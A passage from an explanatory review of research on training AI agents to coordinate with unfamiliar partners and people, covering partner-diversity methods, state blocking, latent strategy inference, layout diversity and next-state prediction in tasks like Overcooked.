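Later methods therefore make training partners differ on purpose. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained agents on different habits and tested four agents with 25 people. In one kitchen, only the agent trained this way scored higher with people than an expert human partner did. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalise each training partner for entering certain situations, so that it has to find another way to do the task.

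In Kang and colleagues' simplest test, four agents must each reach a different destination, and there are 24 ways to assign the destinations. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves but only 77 with agents from separate training runs, which had learned different assignments. Agents trained with the penalised partners scored 982 and 957 respectively. Kang and colleagues also report good results with people in Overcooked.

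Some recent methods combine varied partners with prediction. The method in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) learns a set of partner strategies, estimates during play which one its partner is using, and adapts its response. The paper reports better results overall than earlier methods, including in a study with people, though the new partners' strategies were similar to those the method had learned.

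Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary the kitchen layouts as well as the partners. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might work better if the agent trained on many layouts, and according to Zhang and colleagues, Jha and colleagues later found that it did. But in a simple foraging task with new partners and new food locations, a self-play agent trained on varied layouts earned only about half as much reward as one that had also trained with varied partners.

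Zhang and colleagues' agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does. They tested it with 73 people in two kitchens it had not trained in. It scored higher than five other agents, four of which had trained in those kitchens, and the participants rated it the most adaptable.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, the agent did clearly worse with unfamiliar artificial partners. This is some of the most direct evidence that learning to predict improves cooperation, although they didn't repeat the comparison with people. The result also doesn't show whether the agent uses its predictions during play or mainly benefits from them in training, as the one-step foragers do.
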